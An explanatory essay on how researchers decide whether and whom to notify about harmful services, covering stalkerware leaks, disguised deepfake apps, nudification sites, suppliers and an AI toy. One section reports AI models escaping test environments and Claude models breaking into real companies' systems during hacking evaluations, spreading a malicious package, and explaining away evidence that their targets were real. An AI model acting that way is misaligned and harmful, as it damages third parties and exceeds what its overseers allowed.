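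The company then sued SPS and Dragon Sector in the District Court of Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, seeking nearly six million zlotys (about €1.4 million), according to Krechetov and Savenkova's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (2024). At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, the judge refused the company's request to close the trial to the public. Railway News' *Hacked Polish Trains* (2025, updated May 2026) still describes a legal dispute, and there seems to be no public report of a judgment as of December 2026.

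In its lawsuit, Newag states that Dragon Sector did not install any modified software. That weakens the theory about careless hackers but helps Newag's copyright claim. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Top System* that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Newag argues that changing a stored setting corrects no error, so the researchers had no need to decompile the program. Woźniak replies that a train that won't move is plainly broken, and that nobody could have known which setting to change without reading the program.

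It is fairly clear that somebody built the locks on purpose, because random faults do not follow the outlines of rival workshops on a map. The evidence that Newag did it is circumstantial. Its technicians could unlock the trains, though the company won't explain how beyond saying that they restored the "integrity" of the systems. The trains belonged to several railways, and an outside saboteur would have needed access to all of them. A separate computer in the driver's cab also seems to have displayed a copyright warning when a train moved after standing for more than 21 days, the same condition as in the locks. Newag cited that warning against the hackers, but its spokesperson said the company did not know what triggered it because it was not the author.

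An unknown third party could still be responsible, but Woźniak points out that a manufacturer would then normally want the researchers' help in finding the culprit. Newag sued them, which counts against its handling of reports, although an innocent company that felt defamed might also sue.

### A network of disguised apps

On 2 November 2026, WIRED reported a similar disguise in AI services. More than 400 connected apps and web domains posed as tools for pet portraits, language lessons or workouts, but under certain conditions they opened a generator of sexual deepfakes. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026) describes one called Viefur, which charged about $4 for 130 digital coins to turn pets into human-looking portraits. Its hidden side offered pornographic templates to which a customer could upload a photograph of a real person. Some of the network's scenes depicted sexual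 violence.

Researchers found the network by following links from thousands of explicit video ads on Facebook and Instagram. Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a non-profit research group, examined the code of one Google Play app that claimed to let people try out hairstyles and clothes, and studied how it communicated with outside computers. 林 (2026) reports in a Taiwanese news article, *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*, that the app showed hairstyles to people who installed it from its ordinary store page. Those who arrived through an ad on Meta's platforms could see a different web page, loaded inside the same app, that made sexual images.

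After each download, the app sent a server the user's language, a unique identifier and a record of how the user had reached the app. The server's reply determined whether the app showed the explicit version or the harmless one. App store reviewers don't normally arrive by clicking on a pornographic ad, so they would have seen pet portraits.

Bouchaud used settings shared between the websites to link 444 apps, though these were never all available at once. On 11 September 2026, 27 of them were on Google Play and 21 were in Apple's App Store. The Google Play apps had more than 350,000 downloads in total, and many were rated suitable for all ages. Bouchaud also counted more than 84,000 ads since January that matched the network's pattern.

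The innocent explanations are weak here. A company testing two versions of an app would assign users at random, but this server apparently sorted them by whether they had clicked on an explicit ad. An intruder might hijack one app but is unlikely to hijack several hundred with the same settings. An age check would be a legitimate reason to hide sexual material, but the apps were open to children and the trigger had nothing to do with age. The operator also sold "diamonds" that users spent on the images. On this evidence, whoever ran the network was complicit by nearly every test in the table.

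The operator's identity is less certain. WIRED found that the apps appeared to belong to Chinese developers and a company registered in Hong Kong, KeLing Technology Limited. Meta says it sent KeLing a formal demand to stop and banned it from advertising in 2025 when it did not comply. If the attribution is right, the operator knew of Meta's objections before most of these apps existed, and Bouchaud believes it went on to buy ads under false payer names. KeLing did not answer WIRED's questions.

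Apple removed 19 apps, including Viefur, after WIRED sent it the domains. Apple said the apps had followed its rules during review and that the developers had later changed the website each app drew its content from. Bouchaud's account differs in that the apps treated users differently from one another. The operator could have used both methods. Two weeks before WIRED published, Apple had added a rule against hiding an app's purpose during review and introducing a harmful feature after approval.

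Google had removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it, and did not comment. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and more than 4,700 business pages linked to the domains, and had blocked 209 apps from advertising. WIRED still saw similar ads and apps as it finished its reporting.

### When the operator discloses the harm itself

In both cases, outsiders exposed a harm that the company denied or hid. Anthropic's case is a contrasting test of the definitions, because the company itself announced the harm its system did.

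On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, across 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations while trying to solve hacking exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left them connected.

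The models caused real damage. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target and got into a database of several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to go further into a security company's network. A third, unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

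Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review. It wrote to the three organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

By the criteria above, Anthropic was careless, though someone judging only by the harm might group it with the deepfake network. It did not know about the break-ins, earned no income from them, stopped the tests and disclosed what had happened. It still deserves criticism, because the earliest of the three incidents dated from April and the evidence had been in its own transcripts since then. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped.

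Disclosure can also serve the company that makes it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the announcement expressed real worry or was marketing, and quotes an analyst's joke that Anthropic was boasting of having three break-ins. The July post did compare Anthropic favourably with OpenAI. It also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values, and noted that the newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real.

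In September Anthropic withdrew much of that. It now judged that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the internet was real. When its researchers reran the newest model from earlier points in the incident, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped only by luck. The company also reported a fourth break-in, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

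These corrections made the company look worse, which is a better sign of good faith than the original announcement. Outsiders still depend on Anthropic's own search for the claim that there were only four such cases. Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI attack but withheld the other transcripts to protect the victims. It has also given METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, wide access to transcripts and staff. Outsiders have another source too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

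### The cost of guessing wrong

A researcher who mistakes a careless operator for a complicit one can accuse it unfairly and prolong the harm. For example, a newspaper might call the maker of a novelty face-swapping app a sex offender's accomplice, when a short email might have led the company to add a filter that week. If the researcher spends months with a regulator over something the operator would have fixed at once, the harm continues in the meantime.

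Treating a complicit operator as a careless one gives it time to prepare. After WIRED contacted KeLing, public links between the company and the deepfake tools seemed to disappear. An operator with a server like the one Bouchaud described could prepare even more easily. That server received a unique identifier from each user, so the operator could show the researcher the harmless version from then on and leave everyone else's app unchanged.

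A researcher can compare the two mistakes roughly. Let *q* be the chance that the operator is complicit, *a* the cost of wrongly treating it as complicit, and *b* the cost of wrongly treating it as careless. Treating it as complicit does less expected damage when

**q > a / (a + b)**

If losing the evidence would be three times as bad as losing a quick fix, the threshold is 25%. In the invented example above, a price list (13%) would fall below it and a disguise (77%) above it. However, a researcher who has already saved the app, recordings of both versions and the server's replies has much less to lose from a warning. If that cut *b* to a third of *a*, the threshold would rise to 75%, and the researcher could warn most operators.

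Both downsides also depend on who is being hurt in the meantime. A week's delay is tolerable when a chatbot has given a bad recipe, but the nudification app may produce pictures of another classmate every day.

Mistaking an indifferent operator for a careless one mostly wastes time. An indifferent operator has no strong reason to destroy evidence, but it will let a 90-day deadline pass if it faces no consequences for doing so. A researcher who is unsure can set a much shorter deadline. Treating an indifferent operator as complicit loses the chance to get it to act with modest pressure. In the worked example, such pressure was enough for the operator that earned nothing from the harm.

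## Whether to tell the operator at all

A researcher may have good reason to notify an operator even after concluding that it is complicit. Such operators hold photographs, messages and other data about the people they harm, and often nobody else can secure that data as quickly.

### Reasons to tell it

The nudification app's operator could probably close the open folder of photographs within minutes of reading an email. Until then, strangers may find it, as they often do with services of this kind. In *I've investigated 'stalkerware' for five years. Here's what I've learned*, Whittaker counts at least 26 sellers of stalkerware, software for secretly spying on another person's phone, that have been hacked or have exposed their data since 2017.

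Customers can suffer too. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 somebody posted data on 106,362 users of MyLovely.AI, an AI girlfriend app, on a dark web forum. The files included email addresses, explicit images and the exact prompts that people had typed, and the app's owner can't retrieve those copies.

The operator may also be able to rebut the charge, because an outsider can easily mistake who owns a service and accuse the wrong company. In *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images*, the security researcher Fowler (2025) describes an open database of mostly pornographic images. The database's name and the watermarks on the images pointed to SocialBook, a Silicon Valley marketing company. But according to the report, a company called DreamX runs MagicEdit, the app behind the images, and has no affiliation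 with SocialBook.

Sometimes an operator's reply supports the accusation. TechCrunch's *Xnspy stalkerware spied on thousands of iPhones and Android devices* describes an exchange with Konext, a software firm in Lahore whose developers' names appeared in leaked data from a stalkerware app, Xnspy. Someone at the firm declined to comment but wrote that "the figures you quoted don't match with what we have", which comes close to admitting that the firm runs the app.

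A dated notice also helps the researcher. If the operator later alleges theft or blackmail, the researcher can use it to show that they asked only for the leak to be closed. It is safest to ask for nothing else. 404 Media's *Multiple Hackers Warned Anti-Porn App Quittr About Security Issue for Months* reports that a researcher named Kaeden, when she warned the app's makers about their open database, added that a bounty "would be highly appreciated". Such requests are routine for ordinary companies, but a complicit operator could quote one as a demand for money.

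### Reasons to keep quiet

Any notice warns the operator that somebody is looking at it. The operator can then delete records, change its name or move to another host before anyone else acts. Even a journalist's request for comment may be enough to prompt this, as the KeLing case suggests.

A report can also help an operator do its harm more reliably. The best example comes from ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. In December 2020 two volunteers, Fabian Wosar and Michael Gillespie, discovered that the DarkSide gang was reusing keys across victims. With a key from one paid ransom, they could unlock other victims' files for free. ProPublica's *The Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Hackers Had a Secret Weapon* (2021) recounts how their team kept this quiet and looked for victims through firms that respond to break-ins.

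On 11 January 2021 the antivirus company Bitdefender, which says it did not know about their work, announced a free tool for unlocking files encrypted by the ransomware gang DarkSide. The next day DarkSide said it had repaired the fault and thanked Bitdefender: "This will make us even better." In May the gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company paid $4.4 million for a key.

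Bitdefender (2021) defends its announcement by arguing that most ransomware attacks never become public, so researchers who work quietly cannot find most of the victims. One of its directors also told ProPublica that gangs learn about secret tools anyway, by posing as victims. Both points are fair, and nobody can know whether the secret would have lasted until May. Still, DarkSide needed only a day to fix the flaw after the announcement alerted it.

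Some flaws help victims, as DarkSide's mistake did, while others, such as an open folder of photographs, hurt them. A researcher can therefore ask who benefits while the flaw remains. A repair protects the victims if strangers are benefiting, but the researcher should keep quiet if victims or investigators are. Telling the operator of the disguised apps about the shared settings that exposed them would have taught it to hide its next network better.

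Some researchers stay silent even about flaws that hurt victims. Vangelis Stykas and Felipe Solferini found easily exploited flaws in several stalkerware apps, including Xnspy. TechCrunch reports that they withheld the details from both the operators and the public because they feared that malicious hackers would benefit. They thought the flaws had probably existed for years, and their silence protects victims only while nobody else finds them. Silence makes sense if the researcher expects the operator to ignore the report or handle it carelessly. Otherwise, a private report gives the operator a chance to fix the flaws.

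### TheTruthSpy

1Byte Software, a Vietnamese company directed by Van Thieu, developed the Android stalkerware app TheTruthSpy and near-identical apps such as Copy9 and MxSpy. A customer who has a few moments alone with someone's phone can install one of these apps, which then hides itself and uploads the person's messages, photographs, calls and location. According to Malwarebytes' *More vulnerable stalkerware victims' data exposed in new TheTruthSpy flaw* (2025), 1Byte tells customers to obtain consent, but also advertises a "stealth mode" that hides the app from the phone's user. Since the company sells secret spying as a feature, it is complicit.

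In 2021 Zack Whittaker, the security editor of the news site TechCrunch, found that the servers behind these apps were exposing the victims' data to anyone on the internet. The flaw was an insecure direct object reference, meaning that the servers gave a record to anyone who supplied its reference, without checking whether they were allowed to see it. The digital rights group EFF put the number of victims at 400,000 or more.

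Whittaker wrote to the developer at every address he could find, including some that weren't public, and put trackers in the emails to see whether anyone opened them. *A massive 'stalkerware' leak puts the phone data of thousands at risk* (Dissent, 2021) quotes his first article, from October 2021, which warned of the leak but withheld almost everything else.

CERT/CC then tried to make contact. Its record, *Mobile device monitoring services do not authenticate API requests* (Stanley and Manion, 2022), lists notices on 2 November 2021 to six of the apps and to Codero, which hosted their servers. It lists no date of notice for 1Byte, whose owner had hidden his identity well. Whittaker heard nothing from the operation or from Codero, although Codero had once taken another leaking spyware firm offline after a press report (Motherboard, *Hosting Provider Finally Takes Down Spyware Leak*).

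CERT/CC and TechCrunch both published on 22 February 2022, 112 days after the notices, rather than CERT/CC's usual 45. The record lists 19 companies and brands and contains no statement from any of them. A year later, CERT/CC reclassified Codero as not affected. Stanley and Manion wrote that they knew of no practical solution, because only the company running the servers could repair them. They also wrote that, because of the shared code, a Copy9 customer could download the full contents of a phone on which somebody else had installed MxSpy.

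The notices don't seem to have made the operator flee, but they didn't protect anyone either, and more people were harmed during the wait. Leaked records show that the apps reached about 9,400 new devices in the six weeks from 4 March 2022. At that rate, they would have reached about 25,000 during the 112-day wait. But publishing sooner might not have spared many of these people, because the six weeks began ten days after publication, when the apps were still reaching new devices.

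Existing victims could learn from publication which apps to look for. But removing stalkerware will probably alert the person who planted it, who may be violent, so CERT/CC told readers to prepare a safety plan before removing it.

A few months later, a source gave TechCrunch a 34-gigabyte database copied from the operation's servers, with about 360,000 device identifiers in it. TechCrunch's *Inside TheTruthSpy, the stalkerware network spying on thousands* explains that reporters extracted the identifiers and built a web page where people could check their phone or tablet against the list. The Coalition Against Stalkerware's *TechCrunch builds spyware look-up tool for Android devices* (2022) points out that a match does not show whether the app is still on the device, and that the list covers only this one family of apps. After another breach in late 2023, TechCrunch added 50,000 more victims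 to the list.

TechCrunch says the leaked data allowed it to notify thousands of people without cooperation from 1Byte. But a researcher can't count on a source leaking the operator's database, and taking one without permission is likely to be a crime.

In August 2025 another researcher, Swarang Wade, found that anyone could reset the password of any TheTruthSpy account and take it over. Wade tried to reach the owner, Thieu, and got no reply. When TechCrunch asked him, Thieu said he had "lost" the source code and could not fix the bug. In *A new security flaw in TheTruthSpy phone spyware*, Whittaker and Franceschi-Bicchierai (2025) reported the danger while the flaw was still unfixed, without explaining how to exploit it.

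Thieu's explanation may be true, since he said he was rebuilding his apps from scratch, but he could have switched off the servers without the source code. Whittaker and Franceschi-Bicchierai tested one of the new apps, MyPhones.app, and found that it relied on the same underlying software as TheTruthSpy, which was by then operating as PhoneParental. In 2022, EFF observed that companies like 1Byte have little incentive to secure their stalkerware when they can sell it again under another name.

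### AI services that leak what they produce

GenNomis was a South Korean image generator that offered face swaps and nudification. On 10 March 2025, Fowler found its storage open to the internet without a password. It held 93,485 files, including logs of users' prompts, ordinary photographs of real people, and what appeared to be AI-generated explicit images of children (Fowler, 2025, *Thousands of AI & DeepFake Images Exposed on Nudify Service Data Breach*).

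He wrote to the company two days later. "They took it down immediately with no reply," he says in The Register's *GenAI website goes dark after explicit fakes exposed* (2025). Several days after that, the websites of GenNomis and its parent company went offline and the database disappeared.

This was a good and fast result for the people in the photographs. In an earlier case with images of this kind, Fowler reported to the FBI and the cloud host, and several months passed before anyone closed the database. But the GenNomis files were also possible evidence of crimes. Fowler does not download such material, so if the company kept no copy, investigators lost the record of what its customers had asked for. A folder named "Face Swap" had vanished before he sent the notice, so the notice did not cause every deletion.

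Other AI services have had similar leaks. Mashable's *'Spicy' AI chatbot and image generator left millions of photos exposed* (2025) covers an erotic chatbot called Secret Desires, and PetaPixel's *AI Image App Leaks 1.5 Million User-Generated Photos* (2026) covers a general-purpose app for restyling pictures and videos. The table also includes Quittr and TheTruthSpy for comparison.

| Service | Reply to the notice | What happened next | Source |
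|---|---|---|---|
| GenNomis | None | Leak closed at once; websites offline within days | Fowler |
| MagicEdit | Thanks, and a promise of a full investigation | Leak closed; website and apps gone before the report came out | Fowler |
| Secret Desires | None | Files inaccessible about an hour after a journalist asked for comment | Mashable |
| Video AI Art Generator & Maker | Not reported | Leak closed shortly afterwards | PetaPixel |
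| Quittr | Thanks and a request for details, then silence | Three researchers had sent warnings before the press got involved | 404 Media |
| TheTruthSpy, 2025 | None to the researcher; "lost" source code, to the press | Flaw still open at publication | Whittaker and Franceschi-Bicchierai |

The four image services all closed their leaks, though at least two of them had been producing sexual images of real people. Closing a leak was in their own interest, because the open storage held customers' uploads and requests, and exposing these could frighten customers away and attract the police. The repair was also easy, since an owner can usually make open storage private by changing a setting, whereas repairing TheTruthSpy would have meant rewriting code. In the earlier formula, the operator bears much of the harm from a leak (a high *λ*), earns nothing from it (*r* is zero) and can end it with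 little effort (a low *F*).

However, an operator may not act even when the fix is easy. Kaeden told Quittr exactly how to fix its database, and the company thanked her and then stopped replying. Secret Desires may also have been reacting more to a journalist's attention than to the leak. Published cases probably make operators look more responsive than they are, because a finder whose notice is ignored may not publicize the case, to avoid leading strangers to the data.

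It is also hard to know how a notice affects the service. GenNomis and MagicEdit disappeared after Fowler wrote to them, but neither gave a public reason, and TheTruthSpy's change of name shows that a service that seems to have gone may only have been renamed. Some companies fix only the faults a researcher reports. *Ethical dilemmas with responsible disclosure* (Munro, 2020) describes a maker of children's tracker watches that fixed one fault, had a related one a year later and another a year after that, and ignored advice to get its security checked properly.

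### Telling the operator only part of it

A researcher can report the leak without mentioning the wider investigation, though they shouldn't lie about their purpose. For the nudification app, the researcher would email the operator the folder's address, explain how to close it and ask for confirmation. They would leave out the fake nudes, the price list and any plan to publish.

Before emailing the operator, the researcher should save whatever they can lawfully keep, such as the app, its advertisements, its terms of service and dated recordings of how it behaves, because the service may be gone within days. The researcher must not copy CSAM. If the folder seems to contain any, they should tell the authorities before telling the operator, so that the authorities have a chance to preserve it before the operator deletes it. If the authorities don't act, the researcher must choose between telling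 the operator, who may destroy the evidence, and waiting while strangers can still see people's pictures.

The email should set a deadline of days, since closing a folder takes little time. Munro, whose firm starts about one disclosure a day, has dealt with several vendors that could have protected people immediately by taking down non-critical services. They left the services running, kept earning from them and tried to keep the researchers quiet. A researcher should therefore refuse any offer to close the leak in return for silence about the rest.

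Partial notice works less well if the researcher is known for investigating such apps, because the operator can look up the name. A coordinator can pass the report on anonymously and still keep a dated record of it. In TheTruthSpy's case, CERT/CC had no more success with the makers than Whittaker had, but it published a note that gave other security workers an independent account of the flaw and a standard reference number for it. CERT/CC accepts only vulnerability reports, so it could forward a report of the open folder but not a complaint about the fake nudes. It normally contacts the vendor, so a researcher who thinks contact would be dangerous has to explain that before handing over the case.

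The accusation can wait until shortly before publication, when the researcher or a journalist asks the operator for comment. A day or two is usually enough for the operator to deny ownership or correct a fact, and leaves it little time to rearrange its business. A more complicated accusation may need longer. The researcher should report the leak earlier. If the first email about the open folder arrives the day before an article appears and the operator misses it, the article will lead readers to a website where the photographs are still exposed.

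Some victims can be protected without the operator's knowledge. The leaked Xnspy data contained more than 10,000 iCloud email addresses and passwords that customers had used to copy the contents of other people's iPhones. TechCrunch gave the list to Apple before publishing, and Apple could secure those accounts without Xnspy's help.

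## Hosts, app stores, payment firms and model providers

An operator that ignores a researcher still depends on its suppliers, and any of them can stop serving it without the operator's consent. Most would lose little, since one app is a tiny part of their business.

An operator that loses a supplier can look for another. Displacement is the return of a removed service under another name or with another supplier. Because it is so common, a researcher should work out which supplier the operator would struggle to replace before writing to any of them.

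### What each supplier can see and withdraw

| Supplier | What it can see | What it can withdraw | How the operator can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web host | The customer's account, bills and traffic, and usually the files on its machines | The servers | Restore a backup with another host |
| Proxy, such as Cloudflare, which stands between a site and its visitors | Requests to the site, and the address of the real host | Protection against attacks, and faster delivery | Switch to another proxy |
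| Domain registrar | The name and contact details that the operator gave, which may be false | The web address | Register a new one |
| App store | The developer's account, the app's code and its behaviour during review | New downloads | Hide the feature, or move to a website |
| Sign-on provider, such as Google | Which service asks for logins | The "sign in with" button | Ask for an email address and password |
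| Payment firm | The merchant's stated business, its sales and its refunds | Income through that firm | Use an intermediary or cryptocurrency |
| Advertising network | The ads and the pages they lead to | New customers, or income from ads on the site | Open a new account |
| Model provider | Prompts and answers, and the account that sent them | Access to a model on its own servers | Switch models, or run a downloaded one |

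Most of these companies have access to more information than they examine. A host rarely opens its customers' files, and a payment firm sees little beyond a merchant's name and a series of small charges. The researcher usually has to tell them what the service does.

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects hosts and platforms from most civil claims over what their customers post, but it doesn't cover copyright or federal crimes. A host that receives a valid copyright notice has to remove the material promptly or risk a lawsuit, and one that learns of child sexual abuse material has to report it to a national clearinghouse. For most other harms, an American supplier acts only if it chooses to enforce its own terms of service.

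The European Union's Digital Services Act requires every hosting service to accept notices of illegal content. A notice counts as giving the host knowledge of that content if a diligent company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A host that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability.

Other duties come from contracts. ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, requires registrars to act against phishing and malware, but not against harmful pictures on a website. Since 2021 Mastercard has required banks that serve adult websites to check that the sites have documented consent from the people shown. A nudification tool could hardly meet that rule, so a payment firm is a promising recipient of a report if the researcher can show what the merchant really sells.

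### The companies behind deepfake sites

In "The Backbone of Abuse", published on 30 September 2026, Sarah Morgan and Sophie Nightingale of Lancaster University and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College traced the suppliers of websites that publish sexual deepfakes. According to Cole (2026), in *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds*, they collected 400 web addresses through keyword searches and Google Alerts and found 88 sites hosting AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented. They then identified each site's suppliers with public tools such as WHOIS, which shows where a domain is registered.

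Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton Mail were the dominant suppliers. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) gives figures for the 38 sites dedicated to deepfake abuse images. Some totals differ from 38 because a site can have several suppliers of one kind, or none that the tools could detect.

| Service | Leading name | Count among the 38 dedicated sites |
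|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Cloudflare | 33 of 43 identifications |
| Domain name system, which directs a typed address to a site | Cloudflare | 34 of 39 identifications |
| Security certificates | Google | 31 of 38 sites |
| Advertising | Google | 20 of 40 identifications |
| Domain registration | Namecheap | 13 of 38 sites |
| Software for managing the site's content | WordPress | 24 of 27 identifications |
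| Email | Proton Mail | 6 of 19 identifications |

The hosting figure may be misleading because Cloudflare's proxy hides the company that hosts a site's files, so a tool may name Cloudflare as the host instead. If Cloudflare dropped such a site, the files would stay online and the operator would need only a new proxy.

Google told Cole it could not investigate without the specific domains, and that it blocks ads or suspends accounts when it finds non-consensual sexual content. A WordPress spokesperson replied that WordPress is open-source software that anyone can install, and that WordPress.org has no access to independently hosted sites. Farid answered that WordPress.com, a separate service run by Automattic, does host websites. Cloudflare, Proton and Namecheap did not respond.

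Both replies are partly fair. The study established which services were present, but not whether anyone had reported the sites to them. WordPress.org can't remove a site that merely uses its software, even if someone complains. But Google didn't need the researchers to supply most of the addresses, since Novaknown calculates that 34 of the 38 dedicated sites appeared in the first two pages of Google's search results. Some of those searches used a site's name or full address, so an ordinary user might not have found the sites as easily.

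Cloudflare reported no voluntary terminations of domains for the first half of 2025, but 1,475 terminations involving CSAM. A researcher who asks it to drop an adult deepfake site is therefore asking for something it rarely does.

"The Backbone of Abuse" covers sites that publish pictures mostly of celebrities, whom the researchers could recognise. The tools that make such pictures rely on many of the same companies. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, reports on a review of 85 nudification websites that Santiago Lakatos led for Indicator. By the review's estimate, the trade earns up to $36 million a year. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account.

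Some of the sites also took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. WIRED reported in 2024 that 16 nudification sites offered Google's sign-in, and Discord and Apple closed developer accounts connected to sites in that investigation. The later review covered more sites, so the two counts don't establish a rise, but they do suggest that nudification sites still offered the sign-in button after the press coverage.

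### What to put in a report

The person who reads an abuse report may have only a few minutes for it and no knowledge of the service. Google's reply about missing domains shows how easily a supplier can set aside a general complaint. A usable report contains:

- the exact address of each page, app listing or advertisement, with the date and time when the researcher saw it
- the service that this supplier provides to the operator, and how the researcher knows
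- the rule that the operator has broken, in the supplier's own words, and the law if it is clear
- screenshots, recordings or saved pages that let the reader check the claim, with victims' faces and names covered
- what the supplier should withdraw, and which records it should keep for investigators

A complaint to a payment firm is more useful when it gives facts the firm can check. It might state that on a certain date the page at a certain address offered to undress the person in any uploaded photograph for $5, that the firm's name appears at the checkout, and that the firm's terms forbid sexual content made without consent. A message such as "This app exploits women and you should be ashamed" contains no such facts. The researcher can usually reach a checkout page without paying, and should avoid giving the operator money.

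An app store also needs instructions for reaching the harmful feature. In the network of more than 400 disguised apps, the ordinary store page showed only hairstyles. If a report left out the link from the explicit advertisement, a reviewer might have closed the case as unfounded.

Suppliers often forward complaints to the operator for a response, which can expose a researcher who has been careful not to contact it. The researcher should first ask whether the supplier will forward the report, leave out anything that reveals how they found the service, and consider sending the report through a coordinator or a lawyer. A supplier that closes an account may later delete the owner's details and payment history, so if the report describes a likely crime, the researcher should ask the supplier to preserve these records.

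Some procedures are open only to the victim or another rights holder. For example, only a copyright owner or an authorised agent can file a copyright notice. A researcher can report the nudification app itself, but can't file a copyright notice for the classmate's picture without authority from whoever owns the original photograph.

### Catwatchful

Catwatchful was an Android stalkerware app that its maker advertised as invisible and impossible to detect. In June 2025 the security researcher Eric Daigle found a flaw that exposed every customer's login and, through those logins, everything the app had collected. Security Affairs' *A flaw in Catwatchful spyware exposed logins of +62,000 users* reports more than 62,000 customers and 26,000 victims' devices. Daigle worked with TechCrunch's Zack Whittaker, who contacted the app's suppliers.

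| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Daigle finds the flaw and contacts Whittaker |
| 23 June | Whittaker tells Google, whose Firebase service stores the victims' data. Google adds the site to Safe Browsing, its list of dangerous websites, and the Firebase team says it is looking into the matter |
| 25 June | Whittaker tells Hosting.com, which hosts a second server. That server is offline by the end of the day, and the app stops working. He also contacts the person identified as running it, who does not reply |
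| 26 June | The service returns at another address, with the same flaw |
| 27 June | A new filter blocks the flaw |
| 2 July | Daigle publishes. The database on Google's servers is still up |

The host acted within hours, but the removal lasted only a day, and the operator ended the week with better security. The filter gave the people under surveillance some protection from strangers who might steal their data, but none from the customers spying on them. Whittaker had contacted the host and the operator on the same day, so it isn't clear which message led to the repair.

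Daigle's description of the system explains why the operator recovered quickly. The victims' phones sent their photographs and recordings straight to Firebase, and commands to take new ones also travelled through Google. The server at Hosting.com handled accounts, and the operator could copy it to another machine overnight. Moving away from Firebase would have been much harder, because the operator would probably have needed to change the app on every victim's phone.

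Google could therefore have done the most damage to the service, but it still hadn't shut down the database nine days after hearing about it. It may have had a reason, such as preserving evidence. Daigle refers drily to "various cloud providers who claim they'll take it down". If both companies had withdrawn on the same day, the operator would have had to rebuild two systems at once, including the one that held the data.

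Google did help victims in another way. TechRadar's *Security breach reveals Catwatchful spyware is snooping on thousands of phones* reports that the company added warnings about Catwatchful to Play Protect, the malware scanner on Android phones, although it had never offered the app in its store. The operator cannot avoid such a warning by moving its servers, because the scanner looks for the app on the phone itself.

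### Model providers and the FoloToy bear

When an operator uses a model through an API, the provider receives the very prompts that cause the harm.

The Singapore company FoloToy sold a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma. In November 2025 a consumer group, the US PIRG Education Fund, reported that the bear had explained sexual fetishes to testers and told them where to find knives, pills and matches. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) confirms that OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model was the bear's default, suspended FoloToy within days. Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* quotes OpenAI as saying that its rules on protecting minors apply to every developer who uses its API, and that it monitors and enforces them. The suspension followed PIRG's report, so OpenAI's monitoring had either missed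 the bear or led to no effective action.

FoloToy told PIRG that it had suspended sales of all its products for a safety audit. When AFP checked the company's website soon afterwards, the bear was still on sale and now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Later in November, FoloToy announced it was restarting sales after a week of review and testing. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the menu where customers choose the bear's model included two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. Neither company answered when asked whether OpenAI had formally restored access.

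FoloToy had replaced its model supplier within days. OpenAI's suspension could not have dealt with all of the harm, because the advice about knives and matches came, according to Landymore, from tests with a different model, made by Mistral. PIRG's report may still have helped, since FoloToy says it strengthened its filters and seems to have stopped using GPT-4o. A careless operator might respond this way, although a week is a short time for a company-wide audit just before the holiday season.

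A complicit operator could switch providers just as easily, and it may not need one at all. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images, cites a count of almost 35,000 "deepfake" variants of image models on platforms where developers share them. Most were sexual and signalled an intent to make images without consent. Deleting a model from a sharing platform doesn't remove the copies that operators have already downloaded.

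A researcher often can't tell which model a service uses or what name the operator's account is under, so it helps to send the provider the exact prompts and answers, with the time of each. If the provider keeps logs, its staff can search them for that text and find the account. The same evidence would show whether the service runs on someone else's model.

### Whether platforms remove what people report

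Once the nudification app's customer has posted a picture, the classmate has to report it to the platform where it appears. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024) tested how X handled such reports. A team led by Qiwei Li at the University of Michigan used AI to make realistic nude pictures of people who did not exist and posted 50 of them on X. The team reported 25 through copyright claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the other 25 through X's own form for non-consensual nudity.

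X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, according to the university's School of Information (UMSI). It removed none of the 25 reported for nudity during the three-week study. The experiment was small and covered only one platform, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. X risked legal liability if it ignored a copyright claim, whereas ignoring a nudity report meant only that it failed to enforce its own policy.

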